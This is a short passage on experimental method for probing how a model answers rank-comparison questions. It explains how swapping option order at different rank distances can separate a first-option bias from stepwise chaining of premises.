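The tester can learn more by asking each question with the options in both orders at every rank distance. If a model compares imprecise ranks and is biased towards the first option, swapping the options should change its answer mostly for neighbouring items, as the tilt account predicts. If it instead steps through separate premises and picks the first option when it runs out of steps, the swap should change its answer mostly for distant pairs.
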